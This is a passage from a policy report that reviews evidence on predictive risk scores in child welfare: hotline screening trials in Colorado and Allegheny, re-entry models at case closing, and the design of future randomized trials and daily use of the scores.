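1 + [(1 + CV²) × m − 1] × ρ

where m is the average cluster size, CV measures how much cluster sizes vary, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. In their own calculations, Grimon and Mills assumed an average of two children per household, a CV of 0.56 and a correlation of 0.4. With those values the multiplier is 1.65, and the example needs nearly 10,000 reports in each group.

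Randomizing offices requires a much larger sample. If each office handles 1,000 reports and the correlation within an office is only 0.01, the required sample grows by a factor of about 11. The agency would need about 66,000 reports from 66 offices in each group. Running a trial longer can't make up for having only one pilot office and one comparison office.

Two practical problems make the required sample even larger. If staff look at only 73 percent of the available scores, a two-point benefit shrinks to about 1.5 points on average, and the basic requirement rises from 6,000 to about 11,400 per group. Many reports are also unusable. Grimon and Mills' county received 8,309 reports during the trial, but the analysis used only 2,832. The rest included reports with missing scores, repeat reports on families already in the trial, and calls that didn't go through the usual screening teams.

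A county with 1,000 reports a month would therefore need about two years, and possibly much longer. Smaller counties would have to run a trial jointly.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 1, 2020 to March 29, 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and had to agree on whether to send an investigator. The computer assigned each household to one of two groups. The team could look up a score like Allegheny's current one for each child in the first group, but the same screen showed no score for the second.

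The analysis covers 4,681 children. Team notes show that workers checked the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

The control group also served as a silent run. Children with higher scores in this group had more removals, higher risk ratings from investigators and more of the hospital visits that researchers associate with maltreatment. The model's ranking was therefore still informative several years after the 2010–2014 reports it was trained on.

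The researchers measured the effect on children with statewide hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's decisions. They started counting 30 days after a child entered the trial, so that medical checks arranged by an investigator wouldn't be counted as new harm. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
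|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per child | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm per child | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

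None of these results is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but they all point in the same direction. When Grimon and Mills combined them into one index of harm, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher among children who went into foster care during the trial than among the rest. The share of children with extremely high harm, defined as the top 1 percent of the whole sample, was 1.5 percent without the score and about 0.6 percent with it, a difference of around 20 children. The researchers had not planned this last comparison in advance.

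The trial found no clear effect on the agency's own outcomes. Without the score, 61.2 percent of children had another report. The score lowered this by an estimated 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. The estimate is close to the two-point fall in the sample-size example, but the trial was too small to distinguish it from zero.

The trial was even less informative about removals, which affected 3.5 percent of the control group. To detect a 15 percent fall from that level, an agency would need about 17,800 children in each group before allowing for clustering.

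Hospital records and further reports may also give different results because they measure different things. When Grimon and Mills split the further reports by source, those from police fell by 12.5 percent and those from school staff rose by 7.6 percent. Both changes could be due to chance, but the researchers consider police reports more reliable. An agency should arrange access to hospital records before starting a trial.

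### How the score may have helped

Teams screened in about 30 percent of children with or without the score, and a high score didn't noticeably raise a child's chance of an investigation. But teams with the score do seem to have chosen different children to investigate. Among children screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, although this result was only borderline. Among children screened in, investigators found an injury in about 11 percent of cases when teams had the score, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

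A score can help people who don't follow it. The model used the family's history but not the new allegation, and the teams knew this. Grimon and Mills think that having the history summarized in a number left the teams more attention for the call itself. The share of team notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent, and the share with words about timing, such as "prior" or "new", rose from 65 to 69 percent. Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

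This explanation is plausible, but the researchers can't rule out that any reminder of a family's history would have worked as well as a prediction. An agency could test this by adding a third group to its trial, in which staff see a short summary of past reports but no score. If children in that group did as well as children whose teams saw the score, the agency could get the benefit without a predictive model.

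The trial also offers some evidence on whether a high score should automatically trigger an investigation. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not have the tool and only 0.1 above when they did, although the difference was again borderline (p = 0.070). Teams that could see the scores seem to have already found many of the children an automatic rule would have caught.

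The county could not legally leave every decision to the score, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had investigated the highest-scoring 30 percent. Even on assumptions that favored the model, children would probably have fared no better than they did when teams used the score. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than its workers did on their own.

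### Reasons for caution about the Colorado result

The choice of outcome leaves some room for doubt. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans, lists dozens of primary outcomes. From the start, these included hospital visits for injuries, further reports and removals. The researchers added a detailed list of hospital outcomes on September 22, 2022, almost six months after the trial ended but before they received the hospital records. They did not specify in advance how they would combine the outcomes.

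Most of the alternative indexes they tried gave similar results. But when they counted each hospital visit in any of the six categories only once, the p-value was 0.100. Because the result depends this much on the index, it needs to be replicated.

For the first few months, a software fault in the lottery overwrote some families' assignments, and the researchers had to exclude 238 children. The attempted repair made the system draw separately for each sibling when a report named no mother, and the whole family got the score if any sibling drew it. A group of three siblings then had a one in eight chance of landing in the control group instead of one in two.

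After adjusting for family size, Grimon and Mills found no sign that the groups differed at the start. A further 80 children moved from the control group to the score group during the trial. Under the most pessimistic assumption about these children, harm fell by 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.101). Testing the random assignment during the model's silent run might have caught both faults.

The findings on race are weaker than the main result. Without the score, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to screen in a low-scoring Black child than another low-scoring child. This gap almost disappeared when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Across all scores, the gap shrank from 20 points to about 7, a change that could be due to chance.

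An earlier version of the paper also reported strong evidence that the score narrowed gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. That result came from a software error. The corrected estimates still show the gaps shrinking by 55 to 82 percent, but none of the changes is statistically significant.

It isn't clear how well the results would apply elsewhere. The county is 92 percent White and richer than average, and it screened in a smaller share of reports than most agencies. Its staff also decided in groups, while in many agencies a single screener and a supervisor make the decision. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool, and the center also supplied the scores and group assignments. Grimon and Mills did not develop the tool, but their study belongs to a research program that Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein lead.

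The researchers estimate that the tool cost about $280,000 over two years, plus $15,000 a year for maintenance, and that it would save the public $1.25 million because about 20 fewer children would be maltreated. The estimate of 20 comes from the unplanned comparison of extreme harm, which is the least certain finding. The tool could still be good value if the true number were five, but the savings are too uncertain for a county to budget for them.

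Another randomized trial, by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, does little to settle the matter. According to Grimon and Mills, it found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. It randomized by team and day, so families with several reports moved between groups. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, and it was too small to detect effects on children. This is probably the year-long trial that, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, began in Douglas County, Colorado, in February 2019.

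The Colorado trial is still the best evidence that showing hotline staff a risk score can protect children. But a second trial of similar size could easily overturn that finding, so an agency should not count on the same 21 percent fall in injuries. It should treat the result as a reason to run its own trial.

### Morning and afternoon sessions

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical limitation in a large county in the western United States to study a similar score. The county introduced the score on December 16, 2021, but its case management system could display it only in morning screening sessions, so afternoon teams had to decide without it. The data cover October 2020 to September 2023 and contain 129,479 observations, one for each child on each report.

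With reliable time records, this could have been a good natural experiment, using difference-in-differences to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch. But the records were too unreliable to show which earlier sessions had met in the morning, so the researchers instead adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the type of report. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, although the limitations section calls such an estimate "impossible to implement".

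After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. The missing labels make it hard to tell whether the score caused this gap or the gap had existed for years.

The adjusted estimates go in the opposite direction for low-risk reports. They use only the 22,792 observations with supervisor information, apparently including some from before the launch. When teams had access to the score, the share of low-risk children they screened in was about four percentage points lower. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the effect did not extend to higher-risk reports, but the same estimates imply a rise of about five percentage points for children in the "high" category.

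Teams with the score also sent more of the lower-risk families to a less formal assessment instead of a full investigation. All of these effects were small and faded over time, even though recorded use of the score went up. Staff may have learned from the score or stopped taking it seriously, or the predictions may have become less accurate. An agency that stopped its trial after three months could easily mistake an early effect for a lasting one.

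The colors used to display the scores may have influenced decisions. They ranged from green for very low risk to red for very high. The researchers compared reports just below and just above each boundary between colors, where the actual risk was almost the same. Teams screened in more children and ordered more formal investigations just above the boundary between orange and red. Most of the other boundaries made no difference.

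The results on further reports contradict each other. Two tables in the paper give the share of children with another report within 720 days, according to whether the team used the score:

| | Score not used | Score used | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 48.6% | 45.4% | 40,213 |
| Second comparison | 51% | 56% | 12,243 |

The first suggests that using the score reduced further reports, and the second suggests that it increased them. Haim and Vaithianathan mention only the reduction in their discussion.

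Neither comparison is a fair test. Both are based on whether a team used the score, and teams may have looked it up more often for families that worried them. The data also include reports only up to September 1, 2023, 624 days after the launch, so no child whose team saw a score could have been tracked for further reports for the full 720 days. If the first comparison includes children from before the launch, as its size suggests, they had more time to be reported again, which alone could explain the apparent benefit.

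In the second comparison, removals were also more common when teams used the score, at 0.36 percent against 0.13 percent within 75 days and 2.1 percent against 1.7 percent within 720 days. The 720-day difference is not statistically significant. The paper suggests the increase may reflect better targeting of serious cases, but teams could equally have checked the score more often in cases that were already serious.

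Vaithianathan has a professional interest in the results because she led the development of the Allegheny tool and the one in Grimon and Mills' trial. The paper does report the fading effects and the rise in removals, which are unfavorable to the model. It is useful evidence that a score may change little in an ordinary agency, but it can't show whether children were better off.

### Before and after in Allegheny

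Allegheny introduced its tool without random assignment or a control group. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), an independent evaluation from Stanford University, compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch in August 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. It covered only general protective services reports, where staff can choose whether to investigate.

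Their main method was an interrupted time series, which extends the pre-launch trend and looks for a sudden jump or a change of slope at launch. This is better than comparing the averages before and after, because a rate that was already falling would probably have kept falling without the tool. But anything else that changed at the same time can produce the same break.

In Allegheny, the new rules on field screens took effect along with the tool. The rules lowered the age limit for these compulsory home visits from seven to four and added other reasons to require one. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince can't fully separate the effects of the tool from those of the rules, so they describe the effects of the tool "and associated policies".

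A decision to screen in counted as accurate if the agency took further action after investigating, or if another report arrived within 60 days. A decision to screen out counted as accurate if no other report arrived within 60 days. By these measures, accuracy rose for children whom staff screened in, though some of the gain faded. Accuracy may have fallen slightly for children screened out, mostly among those aged four to six, the group affected by the change in home visits.

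Both measures depend on what the agency and callers do, and the evaluation has no independent measure of harm like the hospital records in Colorado.

The share of children screened in had been falling before the launch and stopped falling afterward. The county had hoped that the tool would also make screeners more consistent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among the 11 screeners who handled many reports both before and after the launch, but 11 people are probably too few to reveal a change.

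The results by race are mixed. Accuracy for screened-in children improved more, or for longer, among White children than Black children. The decline in screen-ins also halted more markedly for Black children, so more of them were investigated than if the earlier decline had continued.

A later study by Katherine Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of whom helped build the Allegheny tool, found more favorable results. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, the tool reduced the gaps between Black and White children in screening, case openings and removals from home. The study used difference-in-differences to compare how outcomes changed for the two groups. This method rules out explanations that affected both groups equally, but not those that affected one group more, such as a new policy on home visits.

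An agency can narrow the racial gap by making fewer needless investigations of Black families, by missing more Black children in danger, or by investigating more White families. Grimon and Mills describe the evidence from both Allegheny studies as less clear on children's welfare than on disparities.

The county could learn more from reports of serious abuse, which made up 21 percent of the total in 2017. State law requires it to investigate all of them, so the score can't change whether it investigates. If outcomes for these children shifted at the same time as outcomes for the others, something besides the tool was probably responsible.

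The Stanford evaluation ended in May 2018, six months before version 2 replaced the model it had studied, so it can't show how well the current tool works.

### Scores during an investigation

Some agencies use scores after they have decided to investigate. Martin Eiermann's 2024 study of 121 counties found no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments, according to Haim and Vaithianathan. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions in low-income families may have increased. Los Angeles County's pilot also involved open investigations. An investigator can visit the home and talk to the child by that stage, so an agency can't learn from either project what would happen if it showed scores at the hotline.

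## Past projects and trial design at case closing

An agency planning a trial at case closing has much less past work to draw on than one planning a hotline trial. Wisconsin and Colorado have both used models of re-entry risk, but their evaluations compared matched groups instead of assigning families at random, and neither found that more children stayed at home. Both states used the score to choose which families got extra help, not to decide whether a child could leave care.

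### Wisconsin's aftercare program

From October 2013 to September 2019, Wisconsin offered some families a year of support after a child came home from foster care. James Bell Associates' *Profiles of the Title IV-E Child Welfare Waiver Demonstrations* (2019), which summarizes state experiments for the Children's Bureau, describes the program. Case managers wrote a plan for each family, arranged services such as therapy and transportation, and could pay for basics such as rent. A family qualified only if the child scored high enough on the state's Re-entry Prevention Model.

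University of Illinois researchers built the model from the records of 1,844 children who had gone home in the year to June 2012. They trained it on half of the children and tested it on the other half. The first version had four predictors: the child's disability, a single-parent home, time in care, and the number of earlier service reports. Version 2 kept only the single-parent home and added earlier stays in care, a parent's incarceration as a reason for the removal, the child's difficulties with daily life, and a stay in a treatment foster home. The treatment foster home stay lowered the score. *Implementation of Predictive Analytics in Wisconsin Child Welfare*, a presentation on the project, gives no accuracy figure for either version.

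The presentation describes practical problems more openly. Too few families reached the threshold, so the state lowered it. Workers were often frustrated when a family they thought needed the program didn't qualify. Version 1 also discouraged trial reunifications (in which a child lives at home for a while before formally leaving care), presumably because time in care affected the score. The presentation recommends predictors that workers can't manipulate.

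The evaluation compared 554 families in the program with 462 similar families in counties that didn't offer it. Within a year, 22 percent of the program families and 22.9 percent of the others had a child return to care. The margin of error for the difference is about five percentage points, so the program could have helped modestly or done slight harm. The rates of new reports were also almost equal, at 11.6 and 11.5 percent.

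This result doesn't show whether the model picked the wrong families or the support didn't work. Delivery was uneven, and only 22 percent of families got the minimum number of caseworker visits in every month. Among counties with at least 20 cases, average spending on the support ranged from $13.78 to $45.02 per child per day, or about $5,000 to $16,400 for a full year.

In a public records request, *Child welfare predictive analytics systems*, Feathers (2021) asked the state why it had stopped. A state lawyer replied that the federal demonstration that paid for the program had ended.

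### Colorado's model and coaching

Colorado was meeting the federal goal for getting children into permanent homes within 12 months, but in the year to June 2017, 19.2 percent of those children returned to care within a year. The federal goal was less than 8.3 percent. In April 2017, the National Implementation Research Network at the University of North Carolina began a project with the state, paid for by the foundation Casey Family Programs. The project aimed to identify the families at highest risk of re-entry before their cases closed, and to use that information to plan support.

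By 2018 the nonprofit Eckerd had joined, and the plan had become "predictive analytics plus coaching", according to the National Implementation Research Network's *Partnership With Casey Family Programs and Colorado Department of Human Services*. Adams, Pueblo and Weld counties tried this approach. Caseworkers and supervisors reviewed the selected cases with a coach and used a set of services.

The Social Work Research Center's *Sustained Permanency Project Outcome Evaluation Brief* (2021) found that 35.8 percent of the children in the project returned to care, compared with 14.0 percent of matched children in three other counties. Project children also returned to care at about twice the rate of matched children in the same three pilot counties and of matched children statewide.

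A fair comparison depended on the model, because its score was the most influential variable in the matching. But the score was often far from the observed rate:

| | Project children: predicted re-entry | Project children: observed | Comparison children: predicted re-entry | Comparison children: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 18.1% | 56.0% | 14.1% | 5.8% |
| Pueblo | 22.6% | 41.4% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
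| Weld | 27.2% | 27.6% | 16.5% | 9.1% |

In Pueblo, both groups returned at about twice the predicted rate, so the model seems to be the main problem there. In Adams, the gap between the groups was 50 points, and it's hard to believe that coaching caused all of it. More likely, the county chose children whom its workers already worried about for reasons the model didn't capture. The Social Work Research Center says caseworkers in the pilot counties are good at spotting high-risk children, which fits this explanation. The center thinks the most likely cause is a mixture of harm from the project, unmeasured differences between the groups, and changes in practice that made the model less accurate.

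The evaluators advised against continuing the project in its current form. Staff liked the case reviews and coaching, but the evaluation couldn't separate the effect of these from that of the score. Random assignment would have removed most of the doubt about how the counties chose the children.

### The Broward County projection

York (2017), in *Using Administrative Data to Build Predictive and Prescriptive Models in Child Welfare*, reported a much more encouraging number from Broward County, Florida. York's team used 57,358 cases from 2010 to 2015, a quarter of which came back to the system through a new report of abuse or neglect. One set of models predicted which cases would come back. Another compared similar families who had received different responses, and recommended a response for each new case. York tested the models on the 30 percent of cases held out of training and concluded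 that following the recommendations would have cut the rate of return by 30 percent. (The end of the abstract says 28 percent.)

That would have lowered the rate from 25 to about 17.5 percent, but nobody in the test followed the recommendations. Because of selective labels, held-out cases can't show what would have happened if staff had followed them. If staff sent the most troubled families to court for reasons not recorded in the database, court would look harmful and a milder response would look better than it is.

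The outcome was also a new report rather than re-entry into foster care, and the cases were at the start of the process, so the study provides little evidence about when a child should leave foster care.

### Closing reviews without a model

Agencies already reassess families by hand. The SDM tools include a reassessment for reunification, in which the caseworker rates risk, the parents' visits with the child, and the safety of the home. Wisconsin's aftercare program required a new assessment of each child's needs and strengths when the case closed, but staff completed it in only 39 percent of cases. James Bell Associates report that caseworkers disliked the form and didn't find it useful for planning.

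An agency may learn more from reading old files. *Re-Entry into Out-of-home Care in Milwaukee County* (Wisconsin Department of Children and Families, 2025) reviews 194 re-entries between 2020 and July 2024, looking at the 90 days before each child went home. In about a third of cases, the family had a known need but no documented service for it. Some children had gone to a parent they had never lived with, again with no record of help. A caseworker could check for both problems without a risk score before closing a case.

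A compulsory check can delay case closings, though. In October 2016, after several child deaths, New York City began requiring a conference and official approval before its preventive programs could close a family's case. Over the next four months, closings fell by 40 percent from the same period a year earlier, and programs had no room for new families. The children in those cases were living at home, but a similar slowdown in foster care would keep children away from their families for longer.

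ACF's 2026 brief omits case closing, and the Children's Bureau's grant notice mentions re-entry only in passing. But the notice lists further application deadlines in June 2027 and June 2028, when an agency could propose a trial at case closing if money is available. Nebraska DHHS, a current recipient, wants its platform to help children reach permanent homes safely and sooner.

### Why delay is harder to justify than support

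Suppose 35 of every 100 children with a high score would return to care within a year. If the agency keeps all 100 in care longer, 65 of them lose months at home for no benefit. If it instead offers all 100 families extra support, 65 families get help they didn't strictly need, but they can turn it down.

The predictors make delay even harder to defend. A parent can't change most of the facts that version 2 of Wisconsin's model uses, such as being single when the child was removed or having been in jail. It would be very hard to tell a mother who has finished treatment and found housing that her child must wait because of these facts. She would have much less to object to if the same facts qualified her for help with the rent. The Wisconsin presentation similarly argues that linking a score to voluntary services for families already in the system avoids the ethical problem of punitive use.

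An agency shouldn't randomly assign children to stay in care because of a high score alone, which only means that similar children often came back. Sending a child home to be hurt can do more damage than a few more months in care, but a caseworker who knows of a specific danger can already keep the case open and explain why to a judge.

Support can also harm families, because home visits give caseworkers more chances to report them. When Milwaukee County started its own aftercare program in January 2012, before the state's model existed, substantiated maltreatment after reunification jumped by 3.6 percent and then declined. Four comparison counties had no such jump. The visits may have uncovered real maltreatment or lowered the threshold for recording it.

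### How counting only re-entry could lengthen care

Chor and colleagues acknowledge that prediction tools can lead staff to extend a child's stay in foster care. Their measures for monitoring a closing model cover re-entry, differences between groups, drift, and how often caseworkers follow the recommendation, but not time in care. Their appendix also proposes extra training for caseworkers who tend to close cases that end in re-entry, but nothing similar for those who leave cases open too long, so a caseworker could avoid the training by closing fewer cases.

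An agency can lower its re-entry rate without making any home safer. Suppose 400 children are due to leave care this year and 80 of them would return within 12 months. The model flags 100 children, including 35 of the 80. If the agency keeps all 100 in care, only 300 leave and 45 return. The re-entry rate among those who left falls from 20 to 15 percent only because the agency kept the other 100 in care.

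To avoid this, a trial has to count every child it assigned, including those who never left care, and measure days in care as well as re-entry. For example, one child might go home at once, return to care after nine months and stay there for the last three months of the year, while another waits six months and then goes home for good. Judged by re-entry alone, the first case is a failure and the second a success, even though the second child spent twice as long in care. Days in care alone would also mislead, because the first child went through another removal and perhaps more abuse.

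Length of stay and re-entry can move in opposite directions. In a Wisconsin pilot that gave parents public defenders, the median stay in care fell by 0.4 months in the pilot counties and rose by 0.5 months elsewhere (Wisconsin Department of Children and Families, 2021). But re-entry rose by 1.9 percentage points in the pilot counties and by only 0.6 points elsewhere. An official who looked at only one of these outcomes might have canceled the pilot because of re-entry or missed the rise in re-entry altogether.

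Return to care and time in care can also get worse together. An Arizona program that didn't use a predictive model tried to move children out of group facilities by finding relatives and providing services at home. According to James Bell Associates, 22 percent of children who reached a permanent home through the two program offices returned to care within a year, compared with 12 percent in two other offices. Children who entered group care after the program began also spent longer in care, 137 days compared with 115. The offices may have differed in other ways, but extra services don't guarantee a better result on either measure.

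### Three possible trials

An agency could use a re-entry score to trigger a second review before closing, offer extra support afterward, or speed up closing for low-risk families. Each use needs its own trial:

| | Second review before closing | Extra support after closing | Earlier closing for low-risk families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | High-scoring children with a planned exit date | Families about to take a child home, whatever the score | Low-scoring children whose permanent home is ready but who have no exit date |
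| Unit of assignment | Sibling group | Household the child is joining | Sibling group |
| Comparison group | Usual closing process | Usual aftercare | Usual monthly reviews |
| One-year follow-up starts | At assignment, and again at exit | When the child goes home | At assignment, and again at exit |
| Re-entry | Should fall | Should fall | Should not rise past a limit set in advance |
| New reports | Should fall | Hard to interpret, since more people see the family | Should not rise past a limit set in advance |
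| Days in care | Should not rise | Should fall if fewer children return | Should fall |
| Family burden | Extra interviews and any delay | Visits and appointments | Less time to prepare for the child's return |

To measure burden, the agency can count visits, appointments and hearings, and ask parents and older children after six months how much trouble these caused. In two of the trials, the agency should also track re-entry for a year after each child leaves care, because a child who leaves six months after assignment has only six months at home in the first year.

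**Second review.** An experienced caseworker from another team reads the file and looks for gaps like those in Milwaukee, such as a child with no therapist near the new home. The reviewer should have perhaps five working days, after which the closing goes ahead. A request to postpone the closing should have to include a specific danger, so that a high score alone can't delay it.

New York City already uses a score to choose cases for a second look, but during investigations rather than at case closing. *LL35* (2024), the city's annual list of its algorithms, describes a quality assurance team that can review about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year and picks those with the highest predicted chance of severe harm.

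A closing trial could include another group of children whose files the agency picks for review at random, regardless of score. If reviewers find as many serious gaps in those files as in the files chosen by score, the agency needs more reviews but doesn't need a model to choose them.

The agency should draw the lottery for extra support after the court has approved the child's return, so the offer can't affect whether the child goes home. Including families with low scores would show whether support helps high-scoring families more than others, a question Wisconsin's evaluation left open. If it does, the score is useful for choosing whom to help. If support helps everyone equally, the agency could offer places by lottery or need. The analysis should compare everyone who was offered support with everyone who wasn't, because families who accept help may already be doing better.

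*Post-Reunification Services*, from CEBC, a clearinghouse that rates child welfare programs, counts clinical, material, financial and social support as aftercare. The agency should specify how much of each it will offer, or a disappointing result will be as hard to interpret as Wisconsin's. Random assignment is feasible here. *A Post-Reunification Service Model* describes a North Carolina program that gives reunified families a "Success Coach". Catawba County expanded the program to five more counties in 2015 as part of a randomized study.

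Some outcomes need to be defined carefully in advance. In Wisconsin, 54.2 percent of program families took a child to an emergency department during the year, compared with 42.2 percent of the others. Program families were also more likely to take a child to the dentist, so case managers may simply have connected them with more medical care. Injury visits would therefore be a better measure than all emergency department visits. The agency should also separate new reports made by its own staff and service providers from those made by neighbors, relatives and schools. If the support lasts a year, checking again at two years would show what happens after it ends.

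**Earlier closing.** This trial addresses an error that re-entry models don't measure, which is keeping cases open too long. For half of the eligible children, the agency would request the next available hearing and give their paperwork priority. The usual safety checks would stay in place. York reports that low-risk families in Broward County were more likely to return to the system if they received services they didn't need, which might support closing cases sooner. But workers may have ordered those services because they saw problems that weren't in the records, so a low risk score alone doesn't justify skipping a safety check.

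All three trials would need many children. By the formula for hotline trials, detecting a fall in re-entry from 35 to 25 percent among high-scoring children takes about 325 children per group, before any allowance for siblings. A county with 100 such exits a year would need more than six years to enroll them. A trial of earlier closing needs even more children, because the agency has to show that re-entry didn't rise. If 8 percent of low-risk children normally return, ruling out an increase of three percentage points takes about 1,300 per group, which only a large state or several counties together could enroll.

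The support trial is the best place to start because it carries the least risk of keeping a child in care and would show whether the score identifies families who benefit from help. An agency should know that before letting the score influence a closing date.

### What the court decides

Because a judge must approve the change, a trial will measure a smaller effect. Suppose second reviews change the caseworker's recommendation in 20 percent of cases, and judges accept half of those changes. The review then affects 10 percent of children. Even if re-entry among them fell from 30 to 15 percent, the rate for the whole group would fall by only 1.5 percentage points, which most trials would fail to detect. The agency should therefore record the recommendation, the judge's order and the exit date separately. If recommendations change but orders don't, the trial's result reflects how the court makes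 decisions more than how useful the model is.

Courts also set the schedule. If a judge reviews a case every six months, a second review that takes one week too long could delay a child's return home by six months. Wisconsin had to allow for a gap of up to 30 days between planned and actual reunification dates. The agency should schedule each second review well before the hearing. It should also split each judge's cases evenly between the trial groups, so that one slow courtroom doesn't distort the result.

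Judges and lawyers need to hear about the trial before it starts. The legal system affected Wisconsin's program more than any other outside body, and some staff said that judges and attorneys still didn't understand the program after the state had tried to explain it. A judge who learns that a family has been offered "high-risk" support could treat the label as a reason to keep the child in care. The support trial prevents this by drawing the lottery after the judge's order. In the other two trials, the agency could keep the score out of its recommendation and argue only from facts that the parents can see and dispute.

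## Putting the score into daily work

A model that did well in a trial can still fail in daily use if staff misread the score or stop looking at it. Before launch, an agency has to decide who sees the score and when, whether it comes with a recommendation, and what happens when a worker disagrees or the system fails.

Two counties with similar models used the scores differently. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) published its rules as of April 2024. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes Douglas County, Colorado, soon after its tool went live.

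| | Allegheny County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A screener recommends, and a supervisor decides | A team agrees on a decision, which a supervisor may review |
| When staff see the score | After the screener has rated risk and safety | After the team's first discussion |
| What the screen shows | A number from 1 to 20, or a high-risk or low-risk label | A number from 1 to 20, and the predicted removal rate at each score |
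| Does it recommend a decision? | Only with a high-risk or low-risk label | No |

### From call to decision in Allegheny

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a researcher's account of sitting beside a social worker, gives an example of what screeners have to judge. A relative had reported that a one-year-old's house was filthy and that the parents were using cocaine and had left the child unsupervised. The parents' records showed past drug problems. But someone from the agency had visited and found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year, and a father who had a job but said he was using drugs again.

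Under the 2024 rules, a report like this would go through five steps:

1. State staff classify the report. The county must investigate alleged abuse as state law defines it, but it can choose whether to investigate most neglect reports, probably including this one.
2. The screener takes details from the caller, adds other members of the household, and matches each person to the county's data warehouse.
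3. The screener rates the level of risk and the threat to the child's safety.
4. The screener runs the tool, which produces one result for the whole report.
5. The screener recommends a response, and the supervisor makes the final decision.

If a report is about a one-year-old and the score is 18 or higher, the screener sees a high-risk label instead of a number, because the household includes a child under 16. The software then sets the decision to "screen in" unless a supervisor changes it. If the score is 17 or lower, the screener sees the number and the software sets no default. The report can't get the low-risk label, which sets the decision to "screen out", because that label requires a score of 12 or lower and no child under seven.

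If the supervisor screens the report in, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. Otherwise, a high score could influence a decision to remove the child and so make the model's prediction come true.

The low-risk rule is broader than it used to be. When the developers tested version 2, the label applied only when the score was 10 or lower and every child was over 12, so the 7.6 percent removal rate from that test doesn't apply to the current rule. It is also hard to tell which version is in use. A chart in the county's 2024 summary labels scores from as early as July 2019 as version 3, but the Allegheny County DHS page about the tool gives no version number or cutoffs. An agency that wants to copy the rules should ask the county for the latest ones.

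### Timing, defaults and failures

Both counties have staff form a view before they see the score. This protects their independent judgment, but it also gives them a position to defend. Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed screeners twice for its evaluation of the launch, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018). In the second survey, three of those who didn't use the score in their recommendations said they had made up their minds before running the tool.

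A sensible compromise is to record the worker's first recommendation, show the score, and then record the final recommendation. This adds a few seconds to each report and lets the agency see when the score changed a decision. One Allegheny screener complained that the software locked the risk and safety ratings once the score appeared. Locking them is useful because it stops staff from adjusting their ratings to match the score, but the software should let staff add a second rating with a reason.

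A default probably influences staff more than a score alone does. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the Allegheny tool's effects on racial gaps were concentrated in high-risk reports, where the default usually applies. High scores are also the most informative, so the study can't distinguish the effect of the default from that of the score. But a default makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, and an agency can even this out by asking staff for a short reason in both cases.

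The threshold for the default also determines how much work supervisors have. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff followed the screen-in default for 61 percent of flagged reports between December 2016 and November 2018. At that rate, a county that receives 1,000 reports a month and flags a quarter of them would have about 98 overrides each month. For each override, the agency should record who made it, the default, the final decision, and any facts the model lacked. A short list of common reasons, such as "wrong person matched" or "caseworker already involved", makes the records easier to analyze, but staff also need space to write their own.

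Some reports will have no score. In Douglas County, the model ran once a day at the close of business, so reports that arrived after 5 p.m. never got one. In Allegheny's first 17 months, 7.5 percent of reports had no score displayed. The system was also slow, sometimes timed out, and couldn't produce a score when a person's identification number was missing, a fault the county fixed in November 2016. When there is no score, the screen should clearly show "no score", and staff should follow a written procedure for deciding without one. Otherwise, someone may treat a missing score as a low one.

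### A monthly list for case closing

A closing model would score every child in care on the first of each month and send each caseworker a list. A caseworker with 15 children would have days to check the records and talk to the parents, whereas hotline staff have minutes.

But a monthly score can quickly go out of date. If a mother finishes drug treatment on the 9th, the list will show the old score for another three weeks. The same names will also keep coming back, and by a child's eighth month with a high score, the caseworker has probably stopped reading that line. The list would be more useful if it showed what had changed since last month and put children with the nearest planned exit dates first.

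A high score alone shouldn't delay a child's exit, so a default doesn't suit this list. The score could instead prompt a check on the family's services, and the caseworker would record the findings and the agency's response.

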